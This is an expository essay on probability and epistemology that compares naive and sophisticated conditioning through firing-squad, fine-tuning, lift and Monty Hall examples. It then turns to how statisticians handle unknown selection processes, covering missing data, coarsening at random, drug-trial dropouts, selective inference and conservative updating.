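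Coarsening at random gives the same answer. A survivor is certain to notice that he is alive, so he makes this observation with probability 1 in every possible world where he survives. He can therefore condition on the fact that he is alive, without also conditioning on his noticing it. The prisoner's death corresponds to an empty throw of the net, which leaves no fish to measure but whose possibility makes a catch informative. Survival is informative in the same way, even though nobody would be there to observe the death.

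We can also check the result by counting. Among 100,000 such prisoners, 1,000 would face squads with orders to miss, and all of them would survive. About 99 of the other 99,000 would survive. So 1,000 of the 1,099 survivors, or 91%, would have faced squads with orders to miss.

The answer changes if someone searches for a survivor. Suppose 1,000 prisoners faced separate squads, and either all the squads had orders to miss or none did. A journalist then interviews a randomly chosen survivor. If the squads shot to kill and each prisoner had a 0.001 chance of surviving, the probability that anyone survived is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Finding a survivor therefore favours orders to miss by only about 1.6 to 1.

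Before he meets the journalist, the survivor's own experience favours orders to miss by 1,000 to 1. When he learns that she picked him at random from all the survivors, that is evidence that there were few. Given his survival, she would have picked him with probability 0.001 if everyone survived, and 0.63 if the squads shot to kill, so his odds fall to 1.6 to 1 too. Her search weakens the evidence, as the reporter's search for three heads does, but his survival alone does not.

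### Fine-tuning

Leslie's case matters to philosophers because of the fine-tuning argument, which Schnall (2009), in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*, calls a relatively new version of the argument from design. It starts from the claim that life could exist only if the constants of physics fell within a narrow range. Defenders say the constants were more likely to fall within that range if an intelligent designer set them than if mindless natural processes did, so they take the fact that the constants permit life as evidence for a designer.

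Elliott Sober objects that we could not have observed constants that rule out life. He thinks we should include our existence as observers in the background when we compare the hypotheses. Both hypotheses then make it certain that we observe constants that permit life, so the observation favours neither. *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) applies this approach to a prisoner who wants to know which of two firing squads he has survived, and concludes that he would have to consider both equally probable.

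Jonathan Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that Sober's view requires us to reject obviously correct inferences like the prisoner's, and that it rests on a confusion about what to treat as background. On Kotzen's account of the dispute, Weisberg would include in the background only conditionals about what the agent could not have observed. For example, the prisoner may assume "if the squad had killed me, I would not be observing anything". That conditional is true whatever the squad's orders were and does not imply that he survived, so his survival remains evidence.

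Kotzen objects that anyone who puts information about the observation in the background has to say how much to include. A fisher with an ordinary net could include the fact that the process ended with a large fish, and then no catch would be evidence of anything. The approach also leads the prisoner and a bystander who sees him survive to different conclusions, because only the bystander could have observed his death. If they instead ask how probable each hypothesis makes everything they know, they reach the same answer.

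A defender of Sober can reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could already assign a probability to the squad's orders, whereas nobody could assign a probability to a designer before existing. Kotzen tests this difference with a case in which doctors, just after fertilization, either stored the egg that became you with care or threw it around the laboratory. You had no earlier opinion about what they did, but it seems clear that your existence favours careful storage. We need to be able to say how likely each hypothesis made your existence, but you need not have held an opinion beforehand.

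This answers the objection from selection but does not establish that there is a designer. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) raises a different objection. Let D be design and L be that the constants permit life. If a designer would certainly produce constants that permit life, Bayes's rule gives Pr(D | L) = Pr(D)/Pr(L). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, design cannot have been more probable than L. According to the paper, the argument therefore defeats itself when it uses design to explain something very improbable.

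The firing squad example shows why the inequality alone is not enough. The probability of orders to miss (0.01) was lower than the probability of survival (0.01099), so the inequality holds, yet the prisoner's survival makes orders to miss highly probable. The paper's other complaint, that the value and meaning of Pr(D) are obscure, is harder to answer, because the prisoner might know how often squads are ordered to miss, but we have no comparable records of how universes begin.

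Some critics accept that there is no selection effect but still reject the fine-tuning argument. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* takes this position, reasoning from the first-person perspective. A comment on the paper raises the possibility that the squad shot badly. If this had a prior probability of 0.05 and gave the prisoner a 0.1 chance of surviving, it would contribute 0.005 to his chance of being alive, half as much as orders to miss. His survival would then be strong evidence against the hypothesis that competent marksmen tried to kill him, but the probability that the squad had orders to miss would be only about 0.63.

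## Should one condition on the fact or on having observed it?

The dispute over the firing squad is partly about what the prisoner's evidence is. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's general rule for such questions, the requirement of total evidence, is that anyone who applies probabilities to a real case should take into account everything she knows. Carl Hempel used pairs of arguments like this one to show why we need the rule. Petersen is a Swede and few Swedes are Catholic, so he is probably not Catholic. But he has made a pilgrimage to Lourdes, and nearly everyone who does that is Catholic, so he probably is. Each conclusion is right given its own premises, but someone who knows both facts needs the probability given both.

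The requirement seems to imply that the traveller in Nepal should condition on having observed the rain in Boston, since she knows that she observed it and not just that it is raining there. *Conditionalization and not Knowing that One Knows* (Bronfman 2014) makes the same point about evidence in general, that it often includes facts about how the agent got it.

This argument assumes that the traveller has probabilities for what she might observe, and that she knows what she has observed. Philosophers and statisticians have questioned both assumptions.

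### Does a conditional probability need a protocol?

In 1985 Glenn Shafer argued that someone who learns B has reason to adopt Pr(A | B) as her new probability for A only if a protocol specifies in advance what she can learn at each step. Without a protocol, Pr(A | B) is still defined.

Bets show the difference. Suppose the traveller buys a ticket that pays 1 if the lodge has television, and the seller will refund her if Boston turns out to be dry. The fair price is 0.1, the probability of television given rain. Once she has heard that it is raining in Boston, the fair price of an ordinary ticket on television depends on how she could have heard. It is 0.1 if the lodge-keeper had promised to find out the weather there and tell her, but 1 if she could have heard the news only from television. The refundable ticket has the same price in both cases, so its price alone cannot determine the later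 price of the ordinary ticket.

A subjectivist, who regards probabilities as degrees of belief, can reply that nobody has to agree on a protocol. The traveller can have degrees of belief about how news reaches her, just as she has them about the weather. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the lodge-keeper tells every guest the weather in Boston, and that otherwise she can hear of it only from television. If it rains there, she is certain to hear of it if there is television and has a 1/2 chance of hearing if there is not. News of rain therefore doubles the odds of television from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 0.18.

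On this reply, Pr(television | rain) is no longer enough, and her opinions about how news arrives take the place of the protocol. Shafer's point still holds when she receives a kind of message she had never considered, because she then has to invent those opinions after she knows which message came. But conditioning on the rain alone does not let her avoid judging how news arrives, since it gives the right answer only if she was equally likely to hear of the rain with or without television.

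### Why the usual arguments for conditioning do not decide the matter

*Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina, 2023) describes the two most influential arguments for conditioning as arguments about plans. Each shows that conditioning is the best plan for responding to new evidence, then assumes that a rational agent carries out her best plan.

David Lewis's argument concerns bets. Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.6 given E, but plans to lower her probability for A to 0.4 if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her three trades, each of which she considers fair when he offers it:

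1. Before she learns anything, he sells her a ticket for 0.6. It pays 1 if A is true, and he refunds her if E is false.
2. At the same time, he sells her a ticket for 0.1 that pays 0.2 if E is true.
3. If she learns E, he buys the first ticket back for 0.4.

If E is false, she gets her refund on the first ticket and loses 0.1 on the second. If E is true, she loses 0.2 on the first and gains 0.1 on the second. She loses 0.1 either way. If she had planned to raise her probability for A above 0.6, he could have reversed the trades.

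The first two trades depend on whether E is true, but the third depends on whether she learns it. If E could be true without her learning it, the bookmaker might never buy back the first ticket, and she would profit if A was true. The argument therefore works only if she learns E exactly when E is true.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued for conditioning in 2006 on grounds of accuracy instead of money. They score probabilities by closeness to the truth, using a strictly proper measure, which means that anyone who holds a given set of probabilities expects it to score better than any other set. One such measure is the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. They prove that conditioning has the best expected score of all the plans available to the agent, provided that the things she might learn form a partition, so that exactly one of them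 is true in each world.

Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the proof also requires the agent to be certain that whatever she learns is true. Let learn(E) now mean that E is the strongest statement she learns. Schoenfield shows that the two assumptions together are equivalent to the agent being certain, for every E she might learn, that learn(E) is true exactly when E is. If only one of the possible statements is true, and she is certain to learn a true one, she must learn that one. Conversely, she always learns exactly one strongest statement, so the learn(E) statements form a partition. If each is equivalent to its own E, the Es form a partition too.

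Under these assumptions, conditioning on E and conditioning on learn(E) give the same probabilities. Both arguments therefore support naive and sophisticated conditioning equally.

One defence of the partition is that evidence is always about experience. According to Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* (2018), Lewis held that the possible lessons of experience always form a partition, presumably because each describes the agent's experience in full detail. Schoenfield tests this kind of defence with someone who turns on a radio and may learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it. We might say she really learns that the radio is reporting rain, but she could get static while the station reports it. We might then say she learns only that she has an experience of hearing such a report, but her experience may also include a British accent and a pause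 before "Singapore", which she could notice or fail to notice. To keep the partition, we would have to hold that she notices everything about her experience that she could learn, and that she never learns anything else directly. Schoenfield doubts both claims, and observes that small children learn things even though they may lack the concepts to describe their own experience.

Gallow describes another defence of the rule that an agent should condition on her evidence. Even if the statements she might learn about the world overlap, she also learns how her opinions have changed in response, and this extra evidence can restore the partition. The defence works only by adding to her evidence the information that naive conditioning leaves out.

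### Two messages that overlap

Suppose a lift is equally likely to be on any of four floors. A display shows "below floor 4" if the lift is on floor 1 or 2, and "above floor 1" if it is on floor 3 or 4. The message shown is always true, but on floors 2 and 3 the other message would be true as well. Someone who knows how the display works sees "below floor 4".

| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
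|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conditioning on the message being true | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Conditioning on having seen the message | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If she plans to condition naively, she loses 0.17 whichever message she sees. Before she looks, the probability that the lift is on floor 2 or 3 is 1/2, so she would sell a ticket on this for 0.50. After either message, naive conditioning raises the probability to 2/3, so she would buy the ticket back for 0.67. Sophisticated conditioning leaves the probability at 1/2 in both cases, so the bookmaker gains nothing.

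*The coherence argument against conditionalization* (Hild 1998) replaces the usual condition in the betting argument with a decision principle that does not require additive utilities. As Zendejas Medina explains, Hild showed that when the possible pieces of evidence can overlap, the only plan that protects an agent from a sure loss is to condition on having learned the evidence E.

Aiming for accuracy leads to the same rule. The squared errors for the four floors add up to 2/3 under the naive plan, wherever the lift is, and to 1/2 under the sophisticated plan. They would add up to 3/4 if we ignored the display, so the naive plan is more accurate than ignoring it but less accurate than the sophisticated plan.

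Schoenfield proves this in general. A plan assigns one set of probabilities to each thing the agent might learn, so she will have the same probabilities throughout learn(E), the group of worlds where she learns E. The plan's expected score is the average of its expected scores within each such group, weighted by the group's probability. Because the measure is strictly proper, the best probabilities for each group are her prior conditional on that group. She should therefore condition on learn(E), even if E is also true in other worlds.

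The proof does not depend on what learning is. Learning could mean coming to know something, coming to believe it, or, as in Jeffrey's rule, having experience shift some of one's probabilities. In the last case, the most accurate plan is to condition on the statement that those shifts have occurred.

Schoenfield concludes that sophisticated conditioning is the rational way to revise beliefs if the rational way is the one with the best expected accuracy.

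### An agent who may not know what she has observed

Sophisticated conditioning makes an agent certain of what she has learned. This resembles the KK principle, whose simplest form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, is that if one knows something, one knows that one knows it. Externalists about evidence reject both claims because they think an agent can have evidence without being able to tell that she has it.

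In one of their favourite cases, which Zendejas Medina sets out, someone is about to open her eyes. If she has an experience of seeing her hand, either the hand is real or a demon is deceiving her. On the externalist account, she learns that she has a hand if it is real, but only that she has the experience if she is deceived. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for no experience, 0.4 for a real hand and 0.1 for deception. If she is deceived, naive conditioning on the experience gives the hand a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But deception is the only case in which she learns just that she has the experience, so sophisticated conditioning would make her certain that a demon is deceiving her. That certainty would be perfectly accurate, but it seems absurd to require it of someone who cannot tell the two cases apart.

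Bronfman argues that conditioning on one's evidence goes wrong when an agent knows something without being in a position to know that she knows it. According to Schoenfield, Bronfman also considers a rule like sophisticated conditioning but rejects it on the grounds that we should compare only procedures the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that the theory is about ideal reasoners, who can easily put "I learned that" in front of any statement they have learned and condition on the result. She also gives the example of a parent who reasonably but wrongly believes that she could never stop being certain that her child is the best player on the team. If we limited the parent to procedures she thought she could follow, she would be required to stay certain even when she could see that the child was mediocre.

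The first reply is convincing for the lift, where anyone can see which message is on the display. It is less convincing for the demon's victim, because to put "I learned that" in front of the right statement, she would have to know whether she had learned about a hand or only about an experience.

Zendejas Medina defends naive conditioning in a different way, by questioning the step from making a plan to carrying it out. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. After the next card she does have it, but she cannot see the other hands and has reason to think one of them is better. She does not have to raise, because she has not learned that the condition of her plan is true. Similarly, the demon's victim has learned E, that she has the experience, but has not learned that she learned it. She should therefore carry out the best plan she made for E, which is to condition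 on E.

This argument assumes that if what she learns rules out no world where E is true, she has no reason to change her preferences among plans for E. That assumption is in dispute in the lift example, because seeing "below floor 4" rules out floor 3 for anyone who knows how the display works, even though the message is true there. Zendejas Medina can reply that such a person has learned more than the message. But then the defence applies only to people who cannot use information about how they learned something, and even they would lose money on the lift if they followed the naive plan.

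Gallow thinks externalists should give up naive conditioning too, because of an argument by Bernhard Salow. Suppose you would like to believe that you are popular, but you give it a probability of only 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows you that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty, but never lifts cup 2. Whichever cup you see, naive conditioning raises your probability of being popular to 1/2, as it does for the contestant's own door in Monty Hall. Repeating this raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and you can continue until you are as confident as you like. Gallow considers any theory that allows this unacceptable.

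### Planning for mistakes

Gallow's alternative is a rule for agents who may respond to the wrong evidence. Gallow compares such an agent to someone in a windowless room who sees a number on a screen and tries to press the matching button. Each button changes her opinions in a particular way, but her hands shake, and she isn't alerted when she presses the wrong one. She can choose beforehand what each button will do and which one to aim for, but she can't control which one she hits.

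Let T(F) mean that experience teaches her F, and U(E) that she responds as she planned to respond to E. Gallow's rule is that her new probability for φ should be

Σ Pr(φ | T(F)) × Pr(T(F) | U(E)),

where the sum covers everything that experience might teach her.

For example, suppose the person watching the lift misreads the display one time in ten, whichever message it shows. If she responds to "below floor 4", there is a 0.9 chance that the display shows this, so she should give floors 1 and 2 a probability of 0.45 each, and floors 3 and 4 a probability of 0.05 each. If she never misread the display, the rule would reduce to sophisticated conditioning. Her probabilities also agree on average with her prior, so she can't use the rule to convince herself that she is popular.

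The rule leaves her unsure even of her own response. Her probability that she responded to "below floor 4" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Conditioning on U(E) directly would have given her the same probabilities for the floors and made her correctly certain of her response. Gallow rejects this for externalists because a plan should start from what the agent learns from experience, not from how she happens to respond to it.

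As Schwarz explains in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, the standard picture rules out such mistakes because it treats the agent as certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to otherwise. In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) drop this assumption and do not start from any account of what the agent's evidence is. They compare plans by how accurate she can expect to be if she *tries* to follow them.

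In one of their examples, a woman is waiting in a café, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be an old friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognizes her friend, but mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time. She then carries out her plan for whichever person she thinks she sees. The table gives her planned probability that it is her friend, and its expected squared error.

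| Plan | If it is the friend | If it is the stranger | Error if she follows the plan perfectly | Error if she tries to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore what she sees | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| condition on externalist evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| condition on having that evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Isaacs and Russell's best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The second row follows the externalist idea that she learns who it is when she sees her friend but learns nothing when she sees the stranger. If she tries to follow this plan, she does worse than ignoring what she saw, because a quarter of the time she is certain that a stranger is her friend. The third row is Schoenfield's rule, which would be perfect if she could follow it but in practice is no better than ignoring what she sees.

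The best plan takes her mistakes into account. The probability that she thinks she sees her friend is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and she is right in two-thirds of those cases. When she thinks she sees the stranger, she is always right.

In another of their examples, naive conditioning does best. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand is equally likely to be at any of twelve positions. Her guess is correct or one position off in either direction, each with probability 1/3. If her evidence is that the hand is at its actual position or next to it, each position gives her different evidence. Under sophisticated conditioning, she would therefore be certain of a single position, and she would be wrong two times in three. The best plan is to spread her probability equally over the three positions, as in naive conditioning. The expected total squared error is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the sophisticated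 plan.

Sometimes neither rule describes the best plan. Isaacs and Russell imagine someone whose brother has a 90% chance of getting into a music school if he wins a competition and a 10% chance if he loses. She is so invested in his success that, whatever probability she aims for, she ends up at 0, 0.5 or 1. If he wins, being certain that he will get in has an expected squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. But under a logarithmic measure, which gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, she should stay at 0.5. In the earlier examples, by contrast, every strictly proper measure recommends the same plan.

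In *Accurate Updating* (2025), Schultheis also distinguishes adopting a rule from following it, and argues that Schoenfield's theorem applies only to following. Externalists still face a problem, because an agent who is confident enough that she would succeed in following sophisticated conditioning should expect a modified version of it to be more accurate than naive conditioning.

In the lift example, the sophisticated plan is better if her probability of reading the display correctly is above 0.75. If that probability is r, the expected squared error is 1.5 − r for the sophisticated plan and 1 − r/3 for the naive one. At r = 0.9 the errors are 0.60 and 0.70, and Gallow's rule does slightly better still, at 0.59. An occasional misreading therefore doesn't justify going back to conditioning on the fact alone.

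### Does "I observed E" start a regress?

As we saw earlier, requiring an agent to replace E with "I observed E" does not start a regress in the space of runs, because a run already includes what she observes. A regress would arise if she had then learned "I observed E" and had to replace it with "I observed that I observed E", and so on without end. Ruling it out this way assumes that her history determines her new beliefs, which externalists deny.

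Schoenfield answers that the rule applies only once to what an agent learns from experience. If she learns E from experience, she must become certain that she learned E, but this certainty comes from her own reasoning rather than from experience, so the rule does not apply again. The same holds if what she learns from experience is already about information, such as "I gained the information that there is a goat behind door 2". She must then become certain that she learned this, and the rule applies no further.

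A further step matters only if an error can occur between one level and the next. In the lift example with misreadings, moving from "the display shows 'below floor 4'" to "I read it as 'below floor 4'" lowers the combined probability of floors 1 and 2 from 1 to 0.9. Moving to "I noticed that I read it that way" changes nothing if she always forms her opinion from her reading, but if she sometimes misremembered her reading before forming an opinion, she would need to allow for that too. The series ends with the event that determines her new opinion.

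She may not be able to tell which event that was. In the café, the best plan gives her the same probabilities as conditioning on "I guessed that it was my friend", but Isaacs and Russell deny that she needs any opinion about her guesses. For them, the guess is a device for calculating the best plan and need not correspond to anything in her mind. *Superconditioning* (2024) develops a related idea from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Even if no statement expresses what an agent learned, we can sometimes represent her change of opinion as conditioning on a statement that her own probabilities don't cover.

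We cannot represent every plan in this way, even if we invent the statements for the purpose. Conditioning on one of several exclusive and exhaustive statements must leave an agent's probabilities unchanged on average, and the naive plan for the lift does not meet this requirement.

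## What can be done when the selection process is unknown?

To condition on having made an observation, an agent needs to know how likely she was to make it in each possible world, and often she has no good way to find out. Statisticians regularly face this problem because patients leave trials and people skip survey questions, usually for reasons nobody recorded.

### Missing at random

Suppose a clinic measures its patients' blood pressure in January and again in June, but some of the June readings are missing. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* (2025) gives the standard classification of such gaps:

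- *Missing completely at random*: the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the data. For example, a computer fault deletes some of the June records.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on data that the researchers have. For example, the clinic recalls only the patients whose January reading was high.
- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on data that the researchers lack. For example, patients stay away in June because their blood pressure has fallen and they feel better.

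Donald Rubin defined "missing at random" in 1976, and Philip Dawid and James Dickey independently proposed similar conditions in 1977. Heitjan and Rubin's coarsening at random (CAR) extends the idea to values known only roughly. All of them sought conditions under which the selection process is *ignorable*, meaning that the recorded facts alone give researchers the same likelihood ratios between hypotheses as they would get by also modelling why the other facts are missing.

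Farewell and colleagues warn that "missing at random" is usually described in a misleading way, as meaning that the pattern of missing values depends only on the observed data. The problem is that which data are observed itself depends on the pattern. The correct condition applies to each fixed pattern separately. The chance of the pattern "January reading only" must depend only on the January reading, and the chance of any other pattern must depend only on the values that pattern would reveal.

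Commenges and Gégout-Petit give a condition that is easier to check for measurements that continue over time, in *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes*. Whether researchers observe a patient at a given moment must depend only on what they have already observed. This condition holds if a doctor schedules the next visit according to the last blood test, but not if the patient comes in whenever he feels ill, unless his doctor already has a record of how he feels.

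As the survey of ten lodges showed, researchers who estimate a frequency also need parameter distinctness, the assumption that any value of the frequency could go with any observation process. Jaeger shows that strong CAR guarantees parameter distinctness and weak CAR does not. In an example adapted from his, three people have each lost their keys. One learns that hers are not in the car, another that his are not at home, and the third learns nothing. Taken at face value, these reports have probability 1 if lost keys are always at the office, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if they are at home half the time and in the car half the time.

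But weak CAR places no requirement on worlds of probability zero. If keys are never at the office, the three observations can have probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, whose product is 4/27. If keys are always at the office, the three probabilities must sum to 1, so their product is at most 1/27. This factor of 4 cancels the 4 to 1 disadvantage of the hypothesis that keys are never at the office, and the two hypotheses tie. Strong CAR prevents this because its limits on the selection process don't depend on the frequencies.

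### A drug trial with dropouts

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug. Sixty stay until the end of the trial, and 45 of them improve. The other 40 leave, and nobody knows how they are doing.

If the researchers ignore the patients who left, they estimate that the drug helps 45/60 = 75% of patients. This estimate is sound if patients were equally likely to leave whether or not they improved. If the researchers assume nothing about the 40 who left, anywhere from none to all of them may have improved, so the rate among all 100 patients is between 45% and 85%. A larger trial with the same proportions, even one with 100,000 patients, would not narrow this range.

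According to Jaeger, if we assume nothing about the selection process or the underlying frequencies, the frequencies that fit the records best are all those we can get by filling in the missing values in some way. He considers this set usually too large to be of practical use. Assuming CAR therefore makes the conclusion precise enough to act on, as well as simplifying the calculation.

### Why the data alone cannot refute CAR

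Testing CAR on their own records would help the researchers, but they cannot do this in the drug trial because very different explanations predict the same results.

| Patients who improve | Chance of leaving if improved | Chance of leaving if not improved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.47 | 0 |

Under each row, we expect 45 patients to stay and improve, 15 to stay and not improve, and 40 to leave. Only the top row satisfies CAR, and the records give us no reason to prefer it to the others.

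Gill, van der Laan and Robins used the phrase "CAR is everything" to sum up their proof that an explanation like the one in the top row always exists when the number of worlds is finite. Whatever the frequencies of the observations, some distribution that satisfies CAR predicts them exactly.

Grünwald and Halpern answer that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because the distribution that satisfies CAR may have to give probability 0 to worlds we consider possible. Suppose a viewer watches many contestants choose door 1 in Monty Hall and records that the host opens door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time. CAR is compatible with this record only if the car is never behind door 1 or always behind it. If the viewer knows that the producers place the car at random, she can reject both possibilities, and therefore CAR, but she could not reject CAR from the record alone.

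Other assumptions about the facts can also make CAR testable. Suppose the 60 patients who stayed were split evenly between two clinics, and the researchers assume that the drug works equally well at both because they assigned patients to clinics at random. Under CAR, those who stayed at each clinic are a fair sample of its patients. If 28 of the 30 improved at one clinic and only 17 of the 30 at the other, chance would produce so large a difference about two times in a thousand. The researchers would have to give up either CAR or the assumption that the drug works equally well at both.

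Jaeger proves that even very simple models of the facts can have this effect. In his example, each case has or lacks two features, A and B, and under the model B matches A equally often whether A is present or absent. Six records show only that A is present, three that B is present, three that B is absent, and one that both are absent. A large enough sample with these proportions would refute strong CAR. Weak CAR would remain possible, but only if A and B always match, which gives two of the four possible worlds probability 0.

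### Finding out about the process

The most direct remedy is to learn how the observations came about. The researchers could call ten of the 40 patients who left, chosen at random. If all ten answer and three have improved, the researchers can estimate that 12 of the 40 improved, for an overall rate of 57%. Ten calls leave a good deal of uncertainty, but it is now ordinary sampling uncertainty, which more calls would reduce.

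Sometimes researchers know the process because they carried it out themselves. Selective inference is the study of conclusions about questions that researchers chose after looking at their data. If they test many treatments and follow up only the most promising, the results that made those treatments look promising will on average be too good, an effect called the winner's curse. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, set out the usual correction. If f(y; θ) is the probability of data y when the true value is θ, p(y) is the chance of selecting the question after seeing y, and φ(θ) is the overall chance of selecting it, inference should use

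f(y; θ) × p(y) / φ(θ).

Suppose many teams each give the same drug to ten patients, and journals publish a result only if at least eight improve. A reader picks a published study at random and finds that exactly eight improved. She wants to know whether the drug helps 80% of patients or 50%.

| | Drug helps 80% | Drug helps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that exactly eight improve | 0.302 | 0.044 |
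| Probability that at least eight improve | 0.678 | 0.055 |
| Probability of eight, given publication | 0.446 | 0.804 |

At face value the study favours 80% by about 6.9 to 1. After the correction it favours 50% by 1.8 to 1, because eight is the weakest result that journals would publish and a drug that helps 80% of patients would often do better.

The correction is right for this reader because she was going to find a published study in any case. If only one team had tested the drug, and she would otherwise have seen nothing, publication would also be evidence for the better drug, and 6.9 to 1 would be correct. The journalist who searched for a survivor differed from the lone prisoner in the same way. García Rasines and Young report a long-standing disagreement about whether to correct for selection. Frequentist methods do, whereas Bayesians have typically held that selection should make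 no difference once the data are observed, though several statisticians have recently challenged this view.

The method also requires researchers to know p(y) almost exactly. García Rasines and Young call the problem "ill-posed" when the selection rule is fully unknown, because many combinations of θ and p would fit the same data. A reader who does not know what journals reject cannot fill in the table's middle row.

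Researchers who are still designing a study can also choose questions whose possible answers never overlap. In the drug trial, "improved", "not improved" and a blank record overlap, since a blank is compatible with either result. The researchers could instead ask whether each patient both completed the course and improved. The answer is yes for 45 patients and no for 55, with none missing. This is a different question, however, and the resulting rate of 45% is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug than to a patient who is sure he will finish the course.

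De Cooman and Zaffalon prove in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that an agent who knows nothing about the selection process may condition on the observed fact alone only if no other observation is possible in any world where that fact could be observed.

### Varying the assumption

When researchers cannot trace the missing patients or redesign the trial, they can report how much the result changes under different assumptions about those patients. If a share r of the 40 patients who left improved, the overall improvement rate is (45 + 40r)/100.

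| Share of leavers who improved | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 85% |

If the standard treatment helps 60% of patients, the new drug is better as long as r is above 37.5%, which is half the rate among patients who stayed. Statisticians call this threshold the tipping point. Doctors who don't know r may still be able to judge whether it could be that low.

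Drug regulators expect analyses of this sort. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) quotes the international guideline ICH E9(R1), which defines sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses that explore how robust a result is to failures of its assumptions. Researchers commonly begin with multiple imputation, filling in the missing values many times from a statistical model and combining the results. They then change the model, for example to "jump to reference", which assumes that a patient who leaves the treatment group does as well from then on as patients in the comparison group. If half of the comparison patients improved, r would be 50% and the overall rate 65%.

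Researchers are still extending the methods to new kinds of data. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) covers trials that measure how long patients survive, and *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* develops a method for explanatory variables with ordered categories.

A comparison between two groups can be more reliable than either group's own figure. Suppose a drug has no effect, so that 60% of patients improve with or without it, and in both groups a tenth of those who improve leave and half of the others do. Among patients who stay, the improvement rate is 0.54/0.74, or 73%, in both groups. Both figures are too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the researchers correctly find no difference. The errors would no longer cancel if side effects drove different patients out of the treatment group.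 *Validity of MMRM-based hypothesis testing under missing-not-at-random mechanisms* (2026) simulates a standard analysis of repeated measurements when some patients drop out because of how well the treatment works. In most settings, the test wrongly found an effect about 5% of the time, as intended. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it does not show that the estimated size of a real effect would be right.

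Someone who needs a single number can put a probability distribution on the size of the departure from CAR. Grünwald and Halpern credit a method of this kind to Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein. If the researchers thought r was equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 75%, they would expect an overall rate of 66%. That figure is only as reliable as their judgement about r, so it makes sense to publish the table as well.

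### Keeping every possible process

De Cooman and Zaffalon propose that an agent who knows nothing about the selection process should condition on her observation under every process that produces only true statements, and keep the whole set of resulting probabilities. They call this *conservative updating*.

Suppose a contestant in the Monty Hall problem has chosen door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 with an unknown probability q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q/(1 + q), which rises from 0 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1, while the probability for door 2 falls from 1 to 1/2.

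De Cooman and Zaffalon let the contestant prefer an action only if it is better under every selection process she has not ruled out. Let q be the probability that the host opens the door he did if the car is behind hers. Switching is better for every q below 1 but only equally good when q is 1, so she has no strict preference, although any payment, however small, would be enough to make her switch. If the host could also have opened no door, a small payment is no longer enough. He might have opened one only because she had chosen the car, so the probability that the car is behind her door can be anything from 0 to 1.

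This seems too cautious for the standard game. Switching never lowers her chance of winning there, and even the slightest suspicion that q is below 1 gives her a reason to switch. The method also has the odd effect of making her opinion less precise. Before the host acts, she gives door 1 a probability of exactly 1/3, but she knows that whichever door he opens, she will then be able to say only that the probability is between 0 and 1/2.

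The caution of conservative updating is easier to defend in de Cooman and Zaffalon's medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is always correct. A patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves the probability that he is healthy at 0.99. But if results go missing only when they are positive, he is certainly ill, and if they go missing only when they are negative, he is certainly healthy. Conservative updating therefore gives the full range from 0 to 1, and de Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the only way to narrow it is to find out how results go missing.

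The method can still give a definite answer when there is enough other evidence. In a diagnostic example in *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014), three recorded findings exclude cancer even though the rest of the patient's profile is missing. Partial knowledge of the process also helps. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) extends the approach to processes that are only partly unknown. Suppose 25 of the 40 patients who left the drug trial did so because they moved house, which had nothing to do with their health. The researchers can then apply the rate of 75% to 85 patients and treat only the other 15 outcomes as unknown, which narrows the range from 45–85% to about 64–79%.

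### Preparing for the worst process

An agent who wants one probability instead of a range might ignore information that she cannot interpret. Grünwald and Halpern raise this option and report that it often does better than naive conditioning. A contestant who ignored the host would keep a probability of 1/3 for her own door, which is right on average whatever q is. But she would also keep 1/3 for the door he opened, even though she can see that the prize is not there.

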